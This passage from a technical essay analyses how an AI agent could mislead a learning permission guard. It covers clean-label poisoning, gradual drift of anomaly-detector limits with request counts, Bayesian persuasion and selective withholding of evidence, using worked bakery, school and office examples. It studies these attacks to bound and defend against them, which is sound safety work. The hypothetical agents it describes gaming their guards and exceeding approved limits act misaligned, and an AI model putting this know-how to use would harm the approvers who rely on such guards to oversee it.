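where t is the fish picture and f is the network's internal description of an image. The first term pulls the altered picture towards the fish in the network's description. The second keeps it looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between them. A person who labels the altered picture "dog" is right. But when the network learns to call it a dog, it also starts calling the fish a dog, because the two look almost the same to it.

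Shafahi and colleagues tried this on 1,099 target pictures, adding one altered picture to about 1,800 training pictures each time. Every attempt succeeded, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. They retrained only the network's last layer in these tests. When they retrained the whole network, they needed about 50 altered pictures and succeeded in up to 60% of attempts.

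*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many attacks on language models similarly swap in synonyms or rewrite sentences so that the text still deserves its label. The review proposes measuring how far an attack's labels agree with those a person would give, instead of just classing attacks as clean or not. Permission laundering would score perfectly, since the approver supplies every label herself. The launderer also doesn't need to disguise its requests, because they are ordinary.

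Diluting the agent's examples with many ordinary ones can fail or even backfire. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of a fixed set of poisoned ones. It also cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. A model can often fit poisoned examples using their ordinary features and ignore the attacker's trigger. Clean examples that share those features can make them less reliable predictors, so the model may rely on the trigger instead.

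Correct examples can have a similar effect on the developer's guard. Suppose a colleague adds a correct refusal of an outside action that touches no secrets. This example eliminates one wrong rule, "no secrets", but leaves "inside" as the only single-condition rule that fits the examples. The guard is now certain to choose "inside", which exposes the passwords.

### Machine teaching

The field of *machine teaching* includes the question of how few examples it takes to teach a learner a chosen rule. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes the field as the reverse of machine learning. The teacher starts with a rule and looks for the smallest set of examples from which the learner will infer the rule. The size of that set is the rule's *teaching dimension*.

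A guard can learn a rule from far fewer examples if they are well chosen. Suppose it has to learn a spending limit to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need about 1,000 random examples. If it picked its own questions, it could halve the remaining range each time and finish after about 10. A teacher who knows the limit could teach it with only two examples, one just below the limit and one just above.

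Zhu and colleagues treat data poisoning as teaching with a harmful goal, and distinguish a lying teacher, who can attach any label to an example, from an honest one, who must use the correct label. A launderer is an honest teacher in this sense, but it tries to teach a false rule. Correct labels never contradict the true limit, so if the guard can express that limit, it always remains among the rules that fit the examples. The launderer can therefore only make the wrong rule fit too and rely on the guard to prefer it.

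The developer's guard can learn "inside" from just two examples, an approval of an inside action without secrets and a refusal of an outside action without secrets. With approvals alone, the shortest rule that fits has no conditions and allows everything. The same examples could fail against a guard with a different preference among rules, so the teacher has to know something about how the learner works. Zhu and colleagues note that a teacher without this knowledge can probe the learner by asking it to predict new cases. An agent gets such information during its normal work, because it sees which requests run at once and which go to the approver.

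Most of the learners in this field treat their examples as independent samples of ordinary life. If a guard does this and its examples contain no refusals, it infers that few actions should be refused.

### What a learner can guarantee

Whether correct examples can mislead a learner depends on the learner and the kind of rule it is trying to learn. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) measures the danger by the *attackable rate*, the chance that an attacker could make the learner get a randomly drawn case wrong by adding correctly labelled examples. This rate can be much higher than the ordinary error rate.

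In a payments version of one of their examples, an approver would refuse every payment, and a guard allows the widest range of amounts in which it has seen no refusal. After many refusals that range is narrow, so the guard is rarely wrong. But an attacker who wants to pay out 700 can collect refusals at other amounts until the gap around 700 is the widest. This works for any amount not yet on record, so the attackable rate is 100%. A guard that allows only the narrowest range covering its approvals, and nothing if it has none, would never allow a payment here. Both guards fit their records perfectly and differ only in how they treat amounts not yet on record.

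The narrow-range guard is an example of the *Closure* algorithm, which allows an action only if every rule that fits the record allows it. Blum and colleagues show that correct examples can't create new errors in this learner. The reason, according to *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?* (Johny, 2026), is that Closure never makes a false allow, however many examples the attacker adds, as long as the labels are correct and the guard can express the true limit. Its only errors are over-refusals, and further correct examples can only reduce them. In the developer's case, Closure would allow only inside actions without secrets. The drawback of this caution is that more requests go to the approver.

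A guard that keeps only what its approvals have in common can still allow too much if its rules can't express the true limit. The guard in the architects' office allowed the payroll sheet because its rules could name one folder or ignore folders entirely, but couldn't express "any folder except Staff". If it had recorded a separate yes-or-no feature for each of the six folders and fifty recipients, the four approvals would have had "not from Staff" in common, along with "not to" each of the 46 contacts who had received nothing. The guard would then have allowed 4 × 4 = 16 mailings, all acceptable, instead of 300.

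Blum and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier has two or more continuous features, no learner can keep the attackable rate low for every linear limit. The attacker can add correct examples that mirror the genuine ones, so that two opposite rules fit the record equally well. The learner has to guess between them, and is wrong half the time about the case the attacker cares about.

A learner can keep the attackable rate low if all ordinary cases stay some distance from the limit. One such learner, which resembles nearest neighbour, covers the space of possible cases with balls small enough that all the ordinary cases in each have the same label. It then gives a new case the label of any recorded case in the same ball. But the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose ordinary cases stay at least a quarter of the space's radius from the limit, and we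 want an attackable rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. By the paper's formula, about 1,850 examples are enough with two features, and about 350 million with ten. A better learner may need fewer, but the paper proves that exponential growth is unavoidable in general. A support vector machine can need exponentially many examples even if the attacker adds only one.

Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, reach a more reassuring result about average error. Their attacker sees n ordinary examples and then adds any number of correctly labelled ones. A learner that simply picks a rule fitting all the examples still has an expected error of at most the order of

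d × log(n/d) / n

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the available rules are. This is the same guarantee as without an attacker. Some more sophisticated learners, which are optimal on ordinary data, do worse. The attacker can force one of them into an expected error of 25% by adding as many examples as there were to begin with, even when the rules are very simple. That learner recovers its optimal guarantee if the attacker has to choose the additions without seeing the ordinary examples.

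This reassurance applies poorly to a learning guard. The n in the formula counts only ordinary examples, and there may be none if the agent chose every request. The result also concerns the average over ordinary actions, but the agent chooses which action comes next. In the developer's example, the rule "inside" is wrong about only 5% of ordinary requests, but an agent that wants the passwords can make all of its next requests fall within that 5%.

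All these results assume that some available rule fits the labels perfectly, but real approvers are less consistent. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies a stronger attacker, who can corrupt a share η of the examples to cause an error on one chosen case. If a perfect rule exists, the best achievable error is proportional to dη. Without one, the attacker can cause additional error of roughly √(dη). With d = 2 and 1% of the examples corrupted, these are 0.02 and 0.14, ignoring constant factors. Inconsistent approvals could therefore let an attacker cause considerably more error, although a launderer would have less power than this attacker because it can't corrupt labels.

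### When the guard leaves out the feature that matters

So far, the developer's guard has recorded both features, so the right refusals could always correct it. Suppose it records only location. Both types of inside action then look identical, and the guard has to allow both or refuse both. No record, however large and representative, could lead it to the true limit. If it allows everything inside, the 5% of requests that touch secrets become false allows, while if it refuses everything inside, it blocks the 85% that the developer would accept. She approves 85 of every 90 ordinary inside requests, so a guard that follows the majority will allow them all.

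Guards can easily miss a feature in this way. For example, a guard that decides by tool name doesn't check who is being paid, and Yang's hand-written rules missed the purpose of a command.

In an ordinary record, the developer would approve some inside actions and refuse others that look identical to the guard. This contradiction would show that the guard's description is missing a feature. An agent that never requests secrets keeps the contradiction out of the record, so the developer sees a rule that fits every case and has no reason to look for a missing feature.

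A feature can also go missing even when the guard receives the relevant information. A guard based on a neural network converts each action into an internal description, and the descriptions may be nearly the same for two actions that a person would consider very different. Shafahi and colleagues' altered pictures exploited this weakness. Their attack was harder when the whole network could learn, because retraining changed the lower layers so that the network no longer described the altered dog and the fish in similar ways. A guard that can revise its internal descriptions may therefore be harder to mislead than one that learns only how to make the final decision from fixed descriptions.

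Recording more features only partly solves the problem, because each new feature also adds types of action that the record may not settle. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight types of action and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A record that settles two of the types leaves 64 rules that fit, compared with four with two features. Some of the added features may also match the approver's decisions only by chance.

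*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example of models picking up such a feature. During training, a planted signal always agreed with the correct answer. When the researchers broke this link, models that wrote out all their reasoning steps usually followed the signal and got the answer wrong. In one case study, a model that saw only the part of the problem it was working on, where the signal was hidden, stayed accurate. The developer's guard could make the same kind of mistake if it recorded the time of day. If the agent made all 40 requests in the morning and her one refusal came in the afternoon, "morning" would fit the record as well as "inside" does, and the guard might allow anything before noon.

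## How many requests does it take to move a guard's limit?

A guard that learns from the actions it has allowed treats each one as an example of normal behaviour. An agent can therefore move the guard's limit in small steps by repeatedly requesting actions that the guard only just allows. The number of requests it needs depends mainly on how much of its history the guard learns from.

### A centre and a radius

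A bakery has an agent that pays its suppliers. The guard allows any payment within $100 of the average past payment, and then includes the new payment in the average. It has 100 payments on record, averaging $500, so it allows anything from $400 to $600. Before the agent could pay someone $900, the average would have to rise to $800.

In this simplest model, the average is the *centre* c and the permitted distance from it is the *radius* r. Actions within the radius pass and then shift the centre. The agent makes the most progress by requesting the highest payment the guard will allow, which is c + r. With n past payments, the new centre is

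(nc + c + r) / (n + 1) = c + r/(n + 1)

The first payment of $600 therefore raises the average by 99 cents. The next one adds r/(n + 2), and the steps keep shrinking because each payment is a smaller share of a growing record. After m payments, the centre has moved by

r × (1/(n + 1) + … + 1/(n + m)) ≈ r ln((n + m)/n)

To move the centre by a distance D, the agent needs about

m = n × (exp(D/r) − 1)

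Now suppose the guard remembers only w payments, and each new payment replaces one that equals the current average. Every step is then r/w, however long the agent continues, and it needs

m = w × D/r

| Distance the centre moves | Highest payment then allowed | Requests with unlimited memory (n = 100) | Requests with a memory of w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | $700 | 172 | 100 |
| 2r | $800 | 639 | 200 |
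| 3r | $900 | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5r | $1,100 | 14,741 | 500 |

The $900 payment requires D = 3r, so the agent needs about 1,909 requests if the guard remembers everything and 300 if it remembers 100 payments. A guard that always drops its oldest payment is even easier to move, because the first payments it drops are the low ones from before the attack. If those were all exactly $500, about 170 requests would be enough.

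The same formulas work when the guard measures several features, such as the amount, the time of day and the number of items. Each action is then a point in space, and the allowance is a ball. The agent's best request is the point where a straight line from the centre to its target crosses the ball's surface.

Many of these requests would not be harmless. Suppose the owner would accept payments of up to $700. If the guard's memory holds 100 payments, the agent's first 101 requests stay within the owner's limit and the other 199 exceed it. By the definition of laundering, the guard has failed as soon as its own limit passes $700, and after that it learns from its own false allows.

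An agent that never requests more than $700 can raise the guard's limit close to $800. The limit can't go above $800, because an average of payments up to $700 can't exceed $700. Raising it to $790 takes about 330 requests if the guard remembers 100 payments, or about 2,600 if it remembers all of them.

### Why guards forget

Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph analysed the version with unlimited memory in 2006, following work on a detector for email viruses. They gave the attacker every advantage, including full knowledge of the detector and control of all new data. Even so, the effort an attack required rose exponentially with distance, which seemed to be good news for defenders. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same exponential formula.

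The result assumes a guard that never discards old data. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) points out that the more data such a guard accumulates, the less it can follow ordinary changes. Suppose the bakery's suppliers raise their prices and the typical payment goes from $500 to $550. A guard with 10,000 payments on record needs another 10,000 to move its average halfway to the new level, while a guard that keeps only 100 needs 69. An attacker would need about 191,000 requests to move the first guard's limit by 3r, but the owner would probably tire of approving the legitimate payments it blocks long before anyone attacked it.

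Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, showed that when a guard has limited memory, the number of requests an attacker needs grows in proportion to how far the limit moves, rather than exponentially. They suggest a large memory as a compromise. By the formulas above, a guard that remembers 1,000 payments takes 3,000 requests to move by 3r, ten times as many as before, but it also takes ten times as long to follow legitimate price changes.

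An attacker can still move a guard's limit when the guard chooses more carefully what to forget. Kloft and Laskov simulated a rule that drops whichever stored point is most similar to the new one, which should keep the guard's memory varied. With 100 stored points, the attacker still made steady progress. When the data had two features, progress over 500 steps was comparable to that against unlimited memory. With 100 features, the rule was less secure than replacing a point at the centre.

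Learning in batches helps only a guard with unlimited memory. If the guard updates its average ten times during the attack, all the requests between two updates have to stay within the same limit. Nelson's formula for this case gives a minimum of 3,440 requests to move the bakery's guard by 3r, compared with 1,909 when the guard updates after every payment. With three updates or fewer, the attack is impossible, because each update moves the average by less than one radius. If the guard keeps only the last 100 payments, however, the agent can fill the guard's memory with payments at the limit before each update. Each update then moves the average by a full radius, so three batches of 100 are enough to move it by 3r.

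Many guards can't stop learning, because the behaviour they judge keeps changing. This gradual change, called *concept drift*, makes old data a poor guide to new cases. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes drift in attack detection as permanent and partly caused by attackers. A guard that could tell honest drift from an attack would not have to choose between staying secure and adapting.

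*Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) reports some success at this. It tested two detectors with fixed thresholds on two network datasets, over 50 steps of either natural drift or one of four attacks. The detector that ignored each node's surroundings raised false alarms during natural drift and missed every attack. The one that took them into account detected all four attacks and raised no alarm during natural drift. For the bakery, the equivalent would be to check who is being paid as well as how much. If flour prices have risen, many suppliers' invoices should go up, while an agent preparing a $900 payment may have to raise the average through one cooperative recipient.

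An attacker can also target such a detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) shows that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them, so testing the classifier alone doesn't establish how secure the combination is.

### When the agent makes only some of the requests

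So far, the agent has made every payment that the guard learns from. Suppose instead that it chooses only a share ν of them, and the rest are ordinary payments averaging $500. Each payment the agent chooses moves the centre forward by r/w. Each ordinary payment pulls it back by D/w on average, where D is the distance the centre has already moved. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, which gives

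D = r × ν/(1 − ν)

On average, the agent can't move the centre further than this, however many requests it makes. If it chooses 5% of the payments, it can raise the bakery's average by only about $5, and if it chooses half, by $100. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) points out that this is a much stronger guarantee than requiring exponentially more effort, because even unlimited effort can't overcome it.

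The guarantee assumes that the guard keeps accepting ordinary payments. Once the bakery's average passes $600, a $500 payment falls outside the radius. The guard refuses it and doesn't learn from it, so ordinary payments no longer pull the average back down. If every ordinary payment is exactly $500, the agent could move the average by $300 by choosing slightly more than half of the payments, rather than the 75% given by the formula.

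Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard, which stops learning and restores an earlier state when the guard refuses too many ordinary requests. This suits a permission guard, since people soon notice when it blocks their work. But the safeguard works only if someone keeps making ordinary requests. If all the requests come from the agent, it can avoid triggering the safeguard by leaving out those the guard would now refuse.

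They tested their results on ten days of web traffic recorded at a research institute, with 20 known attacks on web servers as targets. When the attacker controlled all new data, the detector accepted the attacks after the attacker had replaced between 2% and 35% of its 250 stored requests, or at most about 88. So few were enough because the attacks started close to the detector's limit, at most 0.18 radii beyond it. The attacker progressed about half as fast as the formula predicts, partly because the ideal point in the detector's space often doesn't correspond to any web request that someone could send.

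When the attacker controlled only part of the traffic, the formula gave the minimum share needed to succeed as 5% to 15%, depending on the attack. For one attack, the predicted minimum was 15.2%. In simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

Kloft and Laskov note that sending 15% of the traffic to a busy website takes a lot of resources. An agent with its own guard already makes all the requests, so ν in the formula is the share it can choose freely. If the bakery's invoices fix nine payments in ten, ν is 10% and the agent can raise the average by about $11. A guard that learns from many agents would also limit the influence of any one of them, unless the same attacker had planted instructions in several.

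### Gradual poisoning of a network detector

In industrial plants, it is difficult to do much physical damage while evading a detector, as Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues explain in *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended*. Staying within the existing limit may therefore not be enough, and an attacker who wants to do more damage has a reason to influence the detector's training first.

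The bakery's guard has a fixed radius, but many detectors also learn how much variation is normal, and an attacker can influence that too. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in a large computer network's traffic. It raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from those patterns, as it would if someone flooded one route to overload a victim. The attacker prepares for the flood by sending extra traffic along the same route, mostly when that route is already busy. The detector then learns that large swings on this route are normal.

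In Nelson's results for a network with 12 nodes and 144 routes, the detector missed 3.67% of floods before any poisoning. After a week in which the attacker added 10% to the traffic on the relevant links, it missed 28%. An earlier paper, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), found that letting the detector learn more patterns gave no useful protection.

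The detector retrained every week, after discarding any traffic it had flagged as abnormal. The attacker could get round this by adding a little extra traffic at first and more each week, an approach the researchers named "Boiling Frog". When traffic on the links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. The weekly clean-up removed only about 5% of the extra traffic under the slower schedules, because each week's increase looked normal to a detector trained on the week before. Nelson used simulated traffic for these tests because the real traffic varied so much that the detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without an attacker.

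The proposed repair, also called Antidote, learns its patterns with a statistical method that gives unusual data less influence. It roughly halved the share of missed floods in the one-week attacks. When traffic grew by 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the original missed more than half. When traffic grew faster, it performed worse for a few weeks and then recovered as it rejected more and more of the extra traffic.

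A permission guard may benefit less from this method, because the method needs honest data to compare with the attacker's. In these tests, the attacker poisoned one route out of 144, amid a lot of ordinary traffic. If an agent makes all the requests its guard sees, its steps towards $900 soon make up most of the record, and the old $500 payments become unusual.

### When an approver corrects the guard

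The bakery's guard has learned only from its own allowances so far. A reliable approver can stop the drift if the guard consults her about the right payments. Suppose it refers to her any payment higher than the highest she has approved, and she refuses the first one above $700. If the guard treats the refused amount as a permanent upper limit, no number of further requests can raise its limit past that amount.

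But suppose the guard consults her only about payments outside the radius. All 300 of the agent's requests are inside the radius when it makes them, so the guard never consults her about them, and her good judgement makes no difference.

Checking a random sample of allowed payments would help. If the owner reviews one in 20 as they happen, the chance that she sees none of the 199 payments above $700 is 0.95¹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 27,000. On average, she would find the first after 20 such payments, when the guard's limit was still only about $720. She would find nothing, however, if the agent never requested more than $700. To discover that the guard would now allow $790, she would have to check how it would treat a payment that nobody has requested.

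The timing of the owner's reviews also matters. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that when correct labels arrive late in systems such as fraud detectors, poisoned data may enter retraining before anyone detects it. If the owner reviews payments once a month and the agent makes ten a day, it can complete all 300 requests before her first review.

### What the model leaves out for guards built on language models

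A guard built on a language model may have no centre for the agent to move, but if it retrieves the most similar past cases and shows them to the model, one well-placed case could be enough. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) shows this weakness in systems that retrieve documents by similarity. A gate checked each new document before the system stored it, but for 50.6% of 10,200 queries, it admitted a single planted document close enough to the query to rank first. This worked more often for unusual queries (60.9%) than for typical ones (38.4%), because the gate had fewer reference points near the unusual ones. A permission guard with few precedents for some type of action might be similarly exposed there, even if it had thousands for everyday actions. A launderer would still have to find a harmless request that resembles the harmful one closely enough.

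The model also treats each action as a separate point, although the danger may lie in the order. Reading a customer list and sending an email can both be routine, but sending an email straight after reading the list may not be. *TraceAegis* (2025) detects abnormal agent behaviour from the sequence of tool calls and their inputs and outputs. Making a new sequence look normal could take far more or far fewer requests than shifting an average.

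Distance from past behaviour is also a poor measure of whether an action makes sense. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that malicious activity can become statistically normal to a learned model and still be implausible for a human user. It proposes using language models to judge such cases. A language model might flag 300 payments in a row that each exceed the last by a dollar, a pattern the bakery's guard cannot detect.

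This advantage depends on what the guard shows the model. A prompt has limited room, so a guard may include only the most recent decisions. Late in the attack, the model would then see a series of allowed payments around $850, followed by a request for slightly more.

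## Can a guard that knows the agent chooses the evidence still be misled?

A guard that fully accounts for the agent's choice of evidence can still allow unsafe actions, but there is a limit to how often. The guards described so far fail because they treat the agent's requests as a fair sample of ordinary work. Economists have studied cases where the person receiving the evidence doesn't make this mistake.

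### Persuading a judge who isn't fooled

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor's best investigation leads her to convict 60%, even though she knows how he designed it.

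An agent can do the same to a guard. Suppose a school has an agent that looks after its computers and a guard that decides whether to allow whole classes of actions, such as resetting passwords or editing timetables. A class is safe if the head teacher, fully informed, would accept every action in it. The guard knows that 30% of classes are safe, and it allows a class once it judges the probability that the class is safe to be at least 0.5. The agent can demonstrate a class in a trial on a copy of the system, and it chooses what the trial covers.

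The agent's best trial always passes a safe class and passes an unsafe one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 classes, the results are:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe classes | 30 | 0 |
| Unsafe classes | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 classes that pass the trial are safe, which is just enough for the guard to allow them all, including the 30 unsafe ones. The guard correctly accounts for the trial missing 3/7 of unsafe classes and correctly puts the probability that a passing class is safe at 0.5. The agent benefits because the guard can only allow a class or block it. A stricter trial would make the guard more confident that passing classes are safe, but the guard would allow fewer classes.

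### The limit on persuasion

A guard that reasons correctly can't expect evidence to move its belief in a particular direction. If it expected a trial to raise its belief, it should already have raised that belief. Its possible beliefs after the trial, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to its *prior*, the belief it started with. In the school example, the guard has a 0.6 probability of ending with a belief of 0.5 and a 0.4 probability of ending with a belief of 0, so the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is its prior.

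This gives a general limit. Let p be the prior, t the threshold and a the probability that the guard allows the class. When the guard allows the class, its belief is at least t. When it doesn't, its belief is at least 0. So

p ≥ a × t + (1 − a) × 0

and therefore

a ≤ p / t

With a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%. With a threshold of 0.95, it falls to about 32%, slightly more than the 30% of classes that are safe. If the prior is at or above the threshold, the guard allows the class by default, and the agent's best strategy is to provide no evidence.

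The table shows the most that the agent can achieve with 1,000 classes, of which 300 are safe.

| Guard's threshold | Classes allowed | Unsafe classes among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 375 | 75 |
| 0.95 | 316 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 303 | 3 |

The formula gives the same limit for three trials as for 3,000. The agent could run trials until the guard's belief reached the threshold, but the guard's average belief when the agent stopped would still equal its prior. The bakery's guard, by contrast, could be misled by any agent that kept trying long enough. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor would gain no more under any other rules of communication, including rules that let him hide results or lie. The formula therefore covers an agent that doesn't have to report its trials honestly, as long as the guard knows that it doesn't have to.

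However, the limit applies to each class separately. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent's best trial passes an unsafe class about 2.3% of the time. If any one of 30 unsafe classes would serve the agent's purpose, and the trials are independent, the agent has about a 50% chance of getting at least one class allowed.

### Why the guard is no worse off

With no evidence, the school's guard refuses all 100 classes and makes 30 mistakes, all of them over-refusals. After the agent's trials, the guard allows 60 classes and again makes 30 mistakes, all of them false allows. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the guard is no better or worse than before.

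The same is true at other thresholds if they reflect the real costs. Suppose a false allow costs C times as much as an over-refusal. Allowing a class is then worthwhile once the guard's belief reaches

t = C / (C + 1)

A threshold of 0.95 means that a false allow is 19 times as bad as an over-refusal. The agent's best trial leads to about 1.6 false allows per 100 classes, which together are as bad as the 30 over-refusals they replace. A guard can always ignore the evidence, so a guard that uses it correctly can't expect to do worse than it would without any. But the agent's trials give the guard no benefit, whereas a trial that always revealed the truth would have prevented all 30 mistakes. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies this model to AI systems that know more than their users, and examines how much the user still benefits when the system chooses its signals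 to suit its own aims.

This guarantee holds only if the guard has a sound prior. If only 10% of classes are safe but the guard believes 30% are, the agent's original trial passes 10 safe classes and about 39 unsafe ones. The guard allows them all and makes about 39 mistakes, compared with 10 if it had refused everything.

The threshold also has to reflect how harmful each kind of error is. If a false allow is 19 times as bad as an over-refusal but the threshold is 0.5, the 30 false allows do as much harm as 570 over-refusals.

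Finally, the guard has to know how the agent selects its evidence. Suppose the guard assumes the trial catches 99% of unsafe classes. A pass then raises its belief that a class is safe from 0.3 to about 0.98. If the agent instead uses a trial that every class passes, the guard will allow all 100 classes, including the 70 unsafe ones, even with a threshold of 0.95.

A guard that doesn't know how the trial works could try to estimate its reliability from past cases. Sood and Best (2025), in *Frequentist Persuasion*, study a decision-maker who sees only a random sample of past messages, each paired with the truth. As the sample grows, the outcome approaches the one Kamenica and Gentzkow describe, in which she gains nothing from the evidence. With a smaller sample she can do better, because her estimates vary more and the sender has to allow for that. If exactly half of the classes that pass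 the school's trial are safe, there is a 50% chance that fewer than half of a sample of five passing classes will be safe, and the guard would then refuse. A stricter trial would make refusal less likely, so the agent has a reason to choose one.

This advantage depends on a random sample with correct labels. An agent that also chose the past cases could make its trial look more reliable than it is.

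### When silence counts as evidence

So far, the agent could choose a trial but not its result. An agent may instead already know which actions the approver would refuse and avoid requesting them. This selection by omission misled the developer's guard.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why such silence doesn't always mislead. A seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. He knows how many are inside and can't lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he says "at least six", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

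Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold test results but can't falsify them. The proof uses the same kind of averaging as the limit on persuasion. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he never makes a report that makes the product look worse than it is. If some reports made it look better than it is, the buyer's estimates would be too high on average, which can't happen if the buyer is rational. So every report must lead the buyer to the correct estimate. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be.

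In the architects' office, a sceptical guard would notice that the assistant had requested mailings from four folders but never from Staff. It would infer that the owner would probably refuse Staff mailings, and keep referring them to her. The assistant would then gain nothing by avoiding the folder. The guard's decisions would resemble those of the Closure algorithm, which is cautious about any gap in the record, but the guard would be cautious because it treats this gap as evidence that the owner would refuse.

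A guard that keeps complete records has one advantage over Milgrom's buyer, from whom the salesman can hide a bad test result. The agent can't hide a refusal, because the guard has a record of it. The agent can only avoid a refusal by not making the request.

### When silence proves little

Silence is strong evidence only if the guard knows the agent could have spoken. Milgrom assumes the buyer can detect any withholding, and Grossman assumes the buyer knows the seller is informed. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that full disclosure no longer occurs in several later models where the receiver doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it lacks evidence.

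Suppose that 60 of the school's 100 classes are safe and the guard's threshold is 0.5. The agent has read the head teacher's instructions for some of the classes, chosen at random. It shows the guard the instructions that permit a class and hides those that forbid one. If it has read the instructions for 50 classes, it reveals 30 safe ones and hides 20 unsafe ones. Of the 70 classes it hasn't revealed, 30 are safe, so the guard's belief that any one of them is safe falls to 0.43 and it refuses them all. If the agent has read the instructions for only 10 classes, it reveals 6 and hides 4. Of the remaining 94 classes, 54 are safe, so the guard's belief is 0.57 and it allows them all. The guard reasons correctly in both cases, but in the second it allows 4 classes that the agent knows are unsafe.

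An agent's ordinary work creates the same ambiguity. If an assistant has never requested anything from the Staff folder, that may be because it knew the owner would refuse, or because none of its tasks involved the folder. The guard can't tell which explanation is right without knowing which requests the agent could have made.

An agent with a lot of evidence can exploit this uncertainty further. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies senders who drop observations until their data look like the complete results from a better case. Suppose 95% of trials go well for a safe class and 50% for an unsafe one. An agent runs 200 trials of an unsafe class, and 100 go well. It leaves out 95 bad results and 5 good ones, and presents 100 trials with a 95% success rate. If the guard knew that the agent had run 200 trials, it would see that half were missing. Gao shows that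 when the receiver knows how much data there is, attempts to mislead her fail completely. When she doesn't know, senders with little data suffer even if they are honest and their case is good, because she suspects them of dropping some.

If an agent can attach ten past approvals to a request, the guard has to know how many the agent chose from. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman shows her the best ones, and she assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The ten best observations out of 12 are much better evidence than the ten best out of 1,000.

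Full disclosure can also fail because a guard has few possible decisions, a problem that *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines for buyers and policymakers. Suppose a class is equally likely to have a 0.99, 0.96 or 0.92 probability of being safe, the agent can prove which, and the guard allows a class if it thinks that probability is at least 0.95. Unlike the apple seller, who always gained by admitting to one more apple, an agent with a class at 0.99 gains nothing by proving it, because the guard would also allow a class at 0.96. If the agent says "at least 0.92" in all three cases, the guard estimates the average, about 0.957, and allows all three, including the class at 0.92 that it would refuse with full information.

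An agent may also stay silent for the innocent reason that demonstrating a safe class would take longer than the task. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises earlier work in which disclosure costs lead senders with weaker evidence to withhold it.

### The price of scepticism

A guard that distrusts selected evidence will also refuse many good requests. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a proposer who chooses one of several possible proposals and an approver who can't always judge it. In their main example, a proposal is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the approver, where x is never negative and averages 1. About 86% of possible proposals would benefit both, so the approver would accept one chosen at random.

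But the proposer prefers a high x. If he offers the highest of K proposals, its average x is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With four proposals, this is about 2.08, so the approver loses on average and should refuse whatever she can't judge.

When she can sometimes judge a proposal, the proposer risks a refusal if he is greedy. If she accepted everything she couldn't judge, he would be greedy too often. If she refused it all, he would have no reason to be greedy, and she would be wrong to refuse. She therefore accepts some of the time. With eight possible proposals and a one-in-four chance that she can judge the one he makes, about 84% of his proposals benefit them both. She accepts only 17% of those she can't judge, so 34% of all proposals go through.

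This gets worse when he has more proposals to choose from. As their number grows, nearly all the proposals he makes are good for both of them, but her acceptance rate falls towards 25%. If the proposal were drawn at random instead, she would accept whenever she couldn't judge it. Her average gain would rise from 0.1 to 1.03, and his from 0.58 to 0.90.

This suggests that a guard could refuse many good requests from an agent with many tools, even if the agent almost always made good requests. The problem may be less severe than in the model, because a guard can refer a doubtful request to the approver instead of refusing it. But the approver would then face the constant questions that the guard was meant to prevent.

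### Can the agent steer what the guard learns?

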